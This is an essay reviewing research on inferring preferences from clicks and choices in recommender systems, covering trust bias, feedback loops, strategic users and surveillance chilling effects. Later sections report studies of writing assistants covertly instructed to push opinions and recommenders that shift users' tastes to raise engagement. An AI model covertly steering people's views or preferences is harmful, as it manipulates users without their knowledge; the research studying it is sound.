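Inverse propensity weighting fails when people click on a top result they don't want because they trust the system that put it there. In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) call this trust bias and prove that, except in trivial cases, no choice of weights can remove it. Dividing by the propensity can make up for the clicks an item loses to position bias, but trust bias adds clicks, and removing those requires subtraction.

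Suppose everyone looks at the first position, and 40% of those who don't want the item there click on it anyway. Half look at the fifth position, where 10% make this mistake. An item that 20% of people want sits first and gets clicks from 20% + 0.4 × 80%, or 52%. An item that 40% want sits fifth and gets clicks from 0.5 × (40% + 0.1 × 60%), or 23%. Weighting by the share of people who look gives 52% for the first and 46% for the second, so the less wanted item still scores higher. The correction by Vardasbi and colleagues also removes the mistaken clicks, which gives (52 − 40)/0.6, or 20%, for the first item and (46 − 10)/0.9, or 40%, for the second.

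Correcting for mistaken clicks requires the program to know how often people make them at each position, and that rate probably depends on what people think the order means. A user who thinks the feed lists the newest posts first has little reason to trust the top one. A user who thinks an algorithm ranks the posts by quality, when it actually ranks them by expected watch time, has a mistaken reason to trust it. The model uses one rate per position for everybody, so it can be right on average and wrong for both of these users.

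### Items that nobody saw

All these corrections require that the person had some chance of seeing the item. If p is zero, there are no clicks to weight. If p is very small, the estimate becomes unstable. For example, if the app shows a report to one user in a thousand, each click on it counts a thousand times, even if it was accidental. Joachims and colleagues limit this by setting a minimum propensity, which makes the estimate more stable but reintroduces some bias.

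*Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) separates position bias from item-selection bias, where users have no chance of seeing some items. This happens when a list is too short to include every item or so long that nobody reaches the end. Some methods that correct for position bias work only when there is no item-selection bias.

Large recommenders produce such zeros by design. Chapagain (2026) explains in *CASP* that they commonly work in two stages. A candidate generator narrows a huge catalogue to a manageable set, and a ranker then orders what is left. If the generator never proposes reports, the ranker can't display them, however well it has learned to rank. For engineers who use old data to compare possible new systems, Chapagain proposes lowering a system's score according to how heavily its estimated value relies on combinations that the old system rarely displayed.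 This makes the choice between systems more cautious, but it doesn't show what users think of the missing items.

Many large systems also rank items without any randomness, so their data may not show how well even a new order of familiar items would work. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items, which can be shown in six orders. The old system always shows the same order, and a new system would show that order only 10% of the time. The usual weighting counts the value of the other five orders as zero, although the new system would show them 90% of the time. This resembles the error in the feed without reports, because both treat missing evidence as evidence of no value.

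Tanaka and colleagues avoid much of this by relying on the unpredictability of people's clicks instead. Even when the order never changes, users sometimes click on the second item and sometimes on the third. Their method weights each click by how likely people are to click on that item under the new system compared with the old one. The estimate is unbiased if an item's value after a click doesn't depend on the items around it, and if every item that could get clicks under the new system could also have got them under the old one. A report that the old system never displayed fails the second condition.

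### What a change of mind can reveal

Economists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which the observer knows what was available but not what the person noticed. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there. If her favourite is on the second page, her choice doesn't show that she prefers the item she picked.

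One assumption about attention is that removing an item a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which items she considers. This fits people who are unaware of selection particularly well, because someone who doesn't know that an item exists or that she is missing anything can't react when it disappears.

Suppose she picks X from a set containing Y, then picks something else after Y disappears. Classical theory treats this reversal as irrational, but here it reveals that she prefers X to Y. Her attention must have changed when Y disappeared, so she must have noticed Y and still picked X.

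Masatlioglu and colleagues apply this to a supermarket with two aisles. A customer visits only the first, which holds two products. When all four of the shop's products are in stock, the first aisle holds Y and Z, and she buys Z. When Y sells out, the shop moves X into its place, and she buys X. When Z sells out too, T replaces it, and she buys T. The first switch shows that she prefers Z to Y, and the second shows that she prefers X to Z. She therefore prefers X to Y, although she never buys X while the shop has Y. An observer who assumed that she saw every product in stock would conclude the opposite.

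The method can't infer anything about a person's preferences if her choices are perfectly consistent, because she may have considered only the items she picked. Many users of a feed could look like this. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding other data, such as eye-tracking or records from internet shops, or assuming that people always consider at least two options, which would reveal the whole ranking. The method is also difficult to apply to a feed because it compares choices before and after an item disappears, assuming that the person's preferences and habits of attention stay the same. A feed that learns changes many other items in the meantime.

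### When the errors become training data

A program's mistake about someone's preferences can persist when the program also decides what she sees next. Suppose the program running the feed without reports now considers adding them. With the true choice set, it gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 76%, so a report's expected value to her is about 1.76 and a clip's is about 1.24. It will show her a report, and her response will help show which she prefers. With the wrong choice set, it is almost certain that she prefers clips, so it won't show her a report and won't get the evidence that could correct its mistake.

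Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users who were offered ten new items at each step. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained repeatedly on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Repeated retraining made users behave more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they benefited from the items, and more rounds strengthened the effect. Users who benefited less had become more like the others. The simulation fixed everyone's preferences at the start, so only their behaviour converged. Someone who inferred preferences from the choices would have wrongly concluded that tastes were converging.

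More recent simulations start from real records. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The simulated users sometimes picked from a recommended list and sometimes chose for themselves, and the recommender retrained at regular intervals. When Barlacchi and colleagues compared final results, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to consume more varied items. But when they held fixed how often users followed recommendations and tracked those users over time, the variety of each user's choices fell with every recommender they tested.

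The model may exaggerate this narrowing. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the options they consider are the most popular items overall and another 40% come from their own past choices. Both depend partly on what the system recommended earlier, so some narrowing is built into the model. The kind of recommender also matters. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which simulated online shopping, found that purchases became concentrated on already popular items. Some recommenders made customers more alike, but others made them slightly more different.

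The loop can be worse for people the system has little data on. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how groups that get poor recommendations produce less data, which keeps their recommendations poor. It suggests showing more varied content when the system is uncertain about a user, to learn more and to give items a fairer chance of being shown.

Ordinary tests can miss these errors. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a research review, points out that a test on a fixed set of past data can't show how a bias grows as the system retrains. The test data may also come from the same feed. Chaney and colleagues note that such data favour recommenders similar to the one that produced them, so a program that never shows reports can score well at predicting the clicks of people who never saw any.

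## How people act when they know a system is learning from them

People's choices can be easier to interpret when they don't know that a system is learning from them, though not knowing that it selects what they see doesn't have this benefit. If the woman on the train knew that the app was learning from her, she might finish a documentary to look serious, skip a clip that embarrassed her, or like a dull song in the hope of getting better ones. Her choices would then no longer depend only on how much she wanted each item. The best argument for using data from unaware people is that they don't adjust their choices in these ways.

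### Searches after June 2013

The evidence that people hide their behavior comes mostly from studies of government surveillance. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a vast scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then read fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics. It compared traffic over 32 months to terrorism-related articles, chosen using a keyword list from the US Department of Homeland Security. Average monthly views fell by 526,614, or about 19.5%, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

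A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the leaks from a trend already under way. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them at that point. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) explains that this method gave an immediate drop in views of over 30%. The long-term trend changed too, although some sceptics had expected any effect to be brief because people get used to surveillance. A general decline in Wikipedia reading is an unlikely explanation, because views of articles about US government security forces fell much less, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) also reports a steeper fall for the topics that survey respondents considered most private.

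*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries, using independent ratings of each term's sensitivity. Accounts of the results differ. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes a small but definite change in the US and none elsewhere. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says that people in America's main trading partners also searched less, both for terms like "anthrax" and for personal ones like "eating disorder".

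Someone who stops searching for "eating disorder" because she fears surveillance may need the information as much as before. A program that treats searches as a sign of interest would infer that she had lost interest, so her searches from before June 2013 are probably the better guide. This supports learning from people who don't know a system is doing so, but people may hide much less on ordinary platforms, because a music app can't punish them as a government can. Covert records also reflect what people hide from one another. Someone who has never heard of value inference may still avoid liking a post because her colleagues will see it.

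### Literal and pedagogic people

Unlike someone hiding her preferences, a teacher wants the learner to infer them correctly. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person's behaviour literal if she acts only for the result itself, and pedagogic if she acts partly to teach an observer what she wants. A literal learner assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes she is teaching.

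In their example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and has to work out from a person's route whether grass is fine too. If grass is fine, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is off limits, both stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with both possibilities equally likely and sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot expects her to do this half the time if grass is fine and every time if it isn't, so it puts the probability that grass is off limits at two thirds. The pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching and would have used the grass if she could, so it is certain that grass is off limits. If she is actually a literal person who doesn't mind grass, the pedagogic robot is certain of something false. The literal robot is less sure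 than it should be when she is a teacher and grass really is off limits, but it still favours the right answer. An app that treats every skipped clip as deliberate teaching makes the pedagogic robot's mistake when a viewer skips one because her train has arrived.

Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. It treats learning as a game in which a person and a robot share the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function. Let H₀ and H₁ stand for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff. Then:

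U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with a teacher.
2. H₁ is a person who has adapted her behaviour to R₀, and the proof assumes that this doesn't make things worse than H₀ did.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with a literal person.

It follows that treating a literal person as a teacher is at least as bad as treating a teacher as literal. The two can be equally bad, since the inequalities allow ties. In the grass example, both robots guess correctly 75% of the time with a literal person if they only have to name the more likely answer. The pedagogic robot's false certainty does extra harm only when it affects what the robot does next, such as whether it checks its answer.

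Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so the robot had 2³ = 8 possible reward functions to choose from. One group earned points only for its own moves. People in the other group were told that a learner would watch their demonstration before playing on a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points as well. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

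As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, although in theory it should do best with them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the literal robot did no worse with them.

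One reason is that people asked to teach don't always teach as the pedagogic model predicts. Only 70% of them fitted it better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been the more accurate of the two at 90%, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

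Giving the robot a more accurate model of people may not help either, because a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse at inferring what people want. Milli and Dragan show this with nine observations of two types of people. The first type takes action 1 twice and action 2 once, and the second takes action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model makes these actions four times as probable as a rival model does, but it treats action 2 as equally likely from both types, so seeing that action doesn't help tell them apart. It assigns a joint probability of 12.5% to the correct types for all nine observations, compared with 14.8% for the rival. Platforms that choose their models by how well they predict clicks could make this mistake without noticing.

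These results favour interpreting people literally, but not keeping them unaware. Someone who doesn't know that a system is learning from her is plausibly literal, since she can't be trying to teach it. But many literal people may know about the learning and not care to influence it. The second step of the proof counts against collecting data covertly, because it implies that a literal learner does at least as well with a person who has learned to teach it as with one who hasn't. If the person and the learner share a goal, telling her about the learning should help both, provided that her teaching doesn't backfire.

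However, a platform and its user may not share a goal, and the proof doesn't cover that case. A platform that earns money from minutes watched has little reason to act when a user teaches it that she wants to spend less time there.

### Users who plan ahead

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied what people do when they expect a recommender to learn from them. Their model contrasts a naive user with a strategic user, who changes her present behaviour to shape what the algorithm will show her later. The naive user does whatever is best for her now:

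π_naive(Zₜ) = the behaviour B that maximises U(Zₜ, B)

Zₜ is the item the platform shows at step t, B is her response, such as watching or skipping, and U is what she gets out of it. A policy, written π, is a rule for responding to items. The strategic user chooses the policy that she expects to be best over all T steps:

π_strategic = the policy π that maximises E[U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)], given A

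A is the algorithm as she believes it works, and E is the average she expects. Her response now affects what A shows her next. If T is 1, A shows her nothing after she responds, so the policies are the same.

Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to a user now. She believes that watching it will fill her next ten slots with cat videos, which will be worth only 0.2 each because she will soon tire of them. If she skips it, she expects ten varied videos worth 0.5 each. If she is naive and considers only the current video, she compares 1 with 0 and watches. If she is strategic and also counts the next ten, she compares 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 with 0 + 10 × 0.5 = 5 and skips. A program that assumes she is naive will infer from the skip that she doesn't like cat videos. Her belief about the algorithm would affect her choice in the same way even if it were wrong.

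Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people for the experiment and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions on a music player with like, dislike and skip buttons. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what people did, so differences between groups could not come from one group getting better recommendations.

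The experiment had a 2 × 3 design. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and half believed the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some heard that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others heard that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest heard nothing about how it learned.

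People who had heard that likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 among people who had heard that listening time mattered. The abstract reports a ratio of 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8. Expecting personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip more songs in the first five seconds and listen for less time, as if they were giving up some enjoyment to tell the algorithm more.

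Participants might just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who had heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who had heard nothing, although no one had mentioned the buttons to either group. This doesn't rule out the objection, because thinking about listening time could have distracted people from the buttons. The effect of telling people to expect recommendations is more convincing, since that instruction mentioned no particular behaviour but still changed several.

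But every participant in the experiment knew that the researchers would study their behaviour, even those who thought the study was about the general population. The results therefore show that people's beliefs about a learner change what they do, but not how people act when they have no learner in mind. Participants who heard nothing about how the algorithm learned may also have brought habits from Spotify, since the instructions asked them to behave as they would there.

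In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour to algorithms in daily life. One had "liked" a song they hated, by a band they loved, to hear similar bands. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The 47% is rough, because ChatGPT classified the free-text answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of "talking" to an algorithm and hiding things from it, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

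How often people used music services was a better guide than age to who behaved strategically. The promise of recommendations led frequent users to add 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users. Participants over 35 responded at least as strongly on this measure as younger ones. It is therefore risky to assume that older people's clicks simply reflect their tastes, although a split at 35 is weak evidence about people over 65.

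If a platform can't tell strategic users from others, their actions become weaker evidence of what they like. Suppose half of all listeners like a certain song. Those who dislike it skip it 80% of the time, and those who like it skip it 10% of the time. A listener who skips the song then has an 11% chance of liking it. Now suppose half of the people who like the song are strategic and skip it 80% of the time to keep similar songs from filling their feeds. The chance that a listener who skips the song likes it rises to 36%.

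### The cost to minorities

In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) argue that such behaviour can hurt people with less common tastes. In their model, a platform shows a new user a range of items during a "cold start" period, then uses her choices to decide what to recommend. The platform has the same goals as its users, so any harm comes from the strategic behaviour alone.

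Haupt and colleagues' main example has a majority and a minority of users, and three kinds of content. Majority users like everything aimed at the majority, most mainstream content and nothing aimed at the minority. Minority users like most mainstream content and most of what is aimed at the minority, but nothing aimed at the majority. In the outcome they describe, majority users watch what they like. Minority users watch no mainstream content and watch everything aimed at their own group, including items they don't enjoy.

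This example shows why a minority user might avoid content she likes. Suppose she likes 90% of mainstream items and 90% of the minority's favourites, and the cold start shows each of the three kinds of item a third of the time. Watching the mainstream items she likes is worth 0.3 to her on average. But because the number of items she watches is partly random, there is a 19% chance that her record will contain mainstream items and none of her group's favourites. The platform would then take her for a majority user and recommend content she never likes. The model counts future recommendations twice as much as present ones, so she would lose 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Her expected loss is 0.19 × 1.8, or about 0.35, which is more than the 0.3 she gains, so she skips the mainstream items.

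A user may exaggerate her tastes by avoiding mainstream content that she likes as much as her group's favourites. A platform that takes her record literally will infer that she dislikes it. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, each member of a group that exaggerates would be at least as well off if the other members stopped. Members who exaggerate lead the platform to expect exaggerated behaviour from everyone like them.

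This result need not contradict Milli and Dragan's finding that teaching helps even when everyone shares the same goal. Their proof concerns one person and one robot, whereas the platform in Haupt and colleagues' model learns from a whole group, so one user's signal changes how it interprets other people's.

That is probably the best theoretical argument for learning from people who don't know about it, since they wouldn't exaggerate. However, a platform can remove much of the incentive to exaggerate without hiding anything. Haupt and colleagues propose an "automatic incognito mode", in which the platform promises to ignore mainstream viewing when it makes recommendations. Minority users could then watch what they like, although the platform would have less information for telling the groups apart. The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform makes its recommendations, but real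 users have only their own theories.

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023, and around 60% said they took steps to shape their feeds. When asked about a private mode that would not record their activity, 28 described something they would watch more of. Ten named content they currently avoid being associated with, nine named content they didn't want clogging their feeds, and nine said they would explore more. The records of those 28 people understate their interest in some things, and a program has no direct way to detect this.

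### Comparing people who know with people who don't

Experiments with the ultimatum game come closer to having an unaware group. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to splits of $10 in which their own share ranged from $1 to $6. One group was told that its answers would train an AI that the participants would face in a later session. The control group heard nothing about AI training. Its members knew they were in a study but, unlike everyone in Cen's experiment, were unaware of any system learning from them.

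People training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did. In a second experiment, people training an AI that only others would face rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves. Turning down $3 cost participants at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. But people also report such efforts outside the laboratory. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalised identities in other people's feeds.

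Which group gives the better data depends on what the researcher wants to know. The control group's choices better predict what people will accept when they don't think anyone is learning from them. The choices of people training the AI may be better evidence of how they think an AI should treat people. That is closer to a value than to a preference for $2 over nothing, and a researcher who recorded choices covertly would miss it.

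It isn't clear how much thought people gave those choices, though. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from other people. Accepting low offers would have made them the most money, because they would have collected the cash and taught the AI to accept low offers in future. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following intuition rather than working out what to teach.

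The effects can also last. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found in five experiments that people who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour in a later session, even after they learned that their answers would no longer train anything. If this happens on real platforms, a company can't get data free of the effect just by waiting for people to forget that the system is learning from them.

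Knowing about a system can also change who ends up in its data. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people took part. The threat of a data leak, when its likelihood was unknown, made participants less willing to use AI personalisation but didn't change how they later bargained with algorithms. A system learning from those who still chose personalisation would therefore collect fairly ordinary behaviour, but from an unrepresentative group.

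The most direct recent test is *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), which used the ultimatum game to separate the effect of agreeing to AI training from the effect of reading about it. Most participants agreed, and most chose not to read how their data would be used. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who didn't know about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Since participants chose whether to read, the readers may already have cared more about fairness. But a platform that counts everyone who clicked "agree" as aware would be grouping the readers with a larger number of people who act much as if they had never heard of the training.

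## Systems that change the preferences they measure

An item's prominent position in a feed affects people's clicks only while the item stays there. But if a user develops a taste for old houses from her feed, that taste could last after she stops using the app. A program that infers her preferences should discount clicks caused by the layout, but update its estimate if what she wants has changed. The program can't distinguish these cases from click data alone.

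Suppose the app shows her equal numbers of restoration and football clips in March, and 62% of the clips she picks are about restoration. In April the figure is 73%. The odds that she picks restoration have gone from 1.65 to 2.72, which is a rise by another factor of 1.65. Under the exponential choice rule, at least four changes would each produce exactly this:

1. The feed now holds 1.65 restoration clips for every football clip, and her tastes are the same.
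2. Restoration was worth 0.5 more to her than football in March and is worth 1 more in April, with β = 1 throughout.
3. Her tastes are the same, but β has doubled, so she follows them more consistently.
4. The restoration clips have livelier captions, which multiply the odds by 1.65 for as long as the app uses them.

A log of what the app displayed can show whether the mix changed. To find out whether the captions caused her rise from 62% to 73%, the app would have to bring back the March captions and check whether she returns to 62%. If she stays at 73%, something about her has changed, at least for now. Her choices still can't show whether her tastes are stronger or she just follows them more closely.

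Platforms that judge a feed by engagement have little reason to run this test. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual engagement measures do not account for preference change, good or bad. A system could completely replace a user's preferences and still score well if she kept clicking.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

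Many recommenders display a predicted rating next to an item. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes three laboratory experiments on how these predictions affect people's own ratings. In the first two, viewers rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the third examined the effect within individual participants. Ratings moved towards the displayed prediction, and the shift grew linearly with the amount by which the experimenters had altered it. The shift also depended on how reliable viewers thought the recommender was, so it wasn't just the effect that seeing any number has on people's estimates.

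These viewers had just seen the programme, so they had excellent evidence of their own enjoyment. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people construct a preference when someone asks for it, using the displayed rating as an anchor. The anchor could have made the viewers enjoy the programme more, or only report a higher number.

One rating can't show whether a prediction changed a person's taste or only her report of it, but a series might. Suppose a woman would give a kind of programme 3 stars, the app predicts 4, and her report moves 30% of the way towards the prediction, to 3.3. The app then predicts 3.3 for the next such programme. If only her report moved, she will rate it 3.09, and the app's predictions will gradually return to 3. If her taste itself moved to 3.3, she will rate it 3.3, and the second prediction will appear exactly right. The two possible second ratings differ by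 about a fifth of a star, which would be easy to miss in real data. In both cases the app also underestimates its first error, measuring it as 0.7 stars instead of 1.

### Writing beside a biased assistant

Chatbots and writing assistants can influence opinions as well as ratings. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group, and that it is bad when helping the other.

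Participants who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to write sentences arguing that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

The study measured both what people wrote and what they said they thought once the assistant had stopped making suggestions. The effect on the essays was about d = 0.5, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The effects on the survey answers were 0.22 and 0.19. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but a program that inferred people's opinions from their essays would probably have overstated how far those opinions had moved.

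Some of the gap comes from convenience. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted essays by 0.38 when people finished in under 160 seconds, but still by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from suggestions. The assistant's influence appeared in the first sentence and stayed about level, whereas Jakesch and colleagues would have expected a gradual change if its arguments had been persuading people.

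Only 10% of the participants the assistant agreed with recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second said it had inspired or changed their argument. At the end, participants recalled what they had thought of social media before the task, and the assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Asking people whether a system has changed their minds is therefore unreliable, because they may misremember their earlier views.

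Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. Roughly three quarters of those who used it called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

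Participants' attitudes shifted less when they read the same suggestions as static text, so part of the effect comes from working the assistant's views into one's own writing. But Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, so this can't explain the whole effect. A program that treated rejected suggestions as evidence that the assistant hadn't changed someone's opinions would misjudge these people.

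Warning people about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the shift. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings helped in simulated medical decisions.

Both writing studies deliberately used strongly one-sided assistants. In the 2023 study, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant may be less one-sided, but people use it many times. Both studies surveyed people after a single writing task, so the results show that an opinion can last after the suggestions stop, but not whether it lasts until the following week.

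### Judgements that drift over time

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how an error passes from people to a machine and back to people. Fifty participants saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all the arrays to be so. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

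The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias towards "sad", it reproduced the 3% bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, there was no other pattern to learn, and it called every array sad. Click data are also noisy, so a recommender could exaggerate a slight bias in the same way.

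A new group then worked with the biased network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. The percentages here count only their initial answers, because copying the network can't explain a change in those. Working alone, these participants had called 49.9% of the arrays sad. With the network, they called 50.7% sad in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last.

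Working with other people instead of the AI had no such effect. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with a human. Both the AI's answers and its label contributed to the drift. The share of "sad" answers rose to 55.3% when the researchers told participants that the AI was a person, and to 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI's.

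In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points. The participants' own average overestimate rose from 0.6 points before they worked with it to 2.7 points. A separate group of 50, who worked only with this algorithm for five blocks, drifted by 5 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's bias. The same process can help people. With an accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

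Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. People seem to judge how much a source has affected them partly by how good they think it is, which would make harmful influence the hardest for them to report.

The participants in these experiments still had access to the AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had done a simulated diagnosis task with biased recommendations repeated the system's errors when they later did the task unaided. That is closer to a lasting change than anything in the television or writing studies. But the researchers could tell that people had got worse because faces, dots and diagnoses have right answers. Nobody knows how many restoration clips the woman on the train should want, so a researcher could measure how far her taste had moved and still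 not know whether the change was an error.

### Estimating the change before it happens

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences before they release it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders displayed and what people picked.
2. Train a model to estimate each person's preferences from that history, so that the estimates, put through a choice rule, predict the next pick.
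3. Let the new recommender choose the next list, use the model to simulate the person's pick, add both to the history and repeat.
4. Compare the simulated preferences with "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" suggests two simple standards for judging whether a recommender's influence on a user's preferences is safe. One is the preferences she started with. The other, called natural preference shifts, is the preferences she would develop if the recommender showed her random items. The paper's ideal standard is how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in everything available, but nobody can do that, so there is no data on it.

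The distance from a safe shift is:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ], summing over every step t

Here xₜ is the item she picks under the new recommender and uₜ is her preferences at that point. Both are lists of numbers whose product is the item's value to her. The term uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift, and E is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a restoration clip is worth 0.9 to the woman after a month of the feed but would have been worth 0.3 to her after a month of random clips. Each one she watches then adds 0.6 to the distance.

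Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, since nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. The users started with similar tastes and tended to drift towards whatever the feed made convenient to like. Some tastes also made their choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain by steering people towards those. The table gives the total value of what users consumed, scored by three sets of preferences:

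| Recommender | Their preferences at the time | Their starting preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty scored highest on the first measure, which corresponds to engagement. It did this by moving users' tastes toward a single point in the space of possible tastes. Judged by the users' starting preferences, what they consumed there had slightly negative value.

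The penalised version scores higher on the sum, but the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The loss of engagement caused by the penalty is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and a company that earns money from engagement would be unlikely to agree with that description.

Those figures come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users' preferences changed. When they used the trained model to estimate the changes, they still ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the value of the worst one. Its estimated value was 1.28 instead of −0.08 when judged by starting preferences, and 2.05 instead of −1.09 when judged by random-feed preferences.

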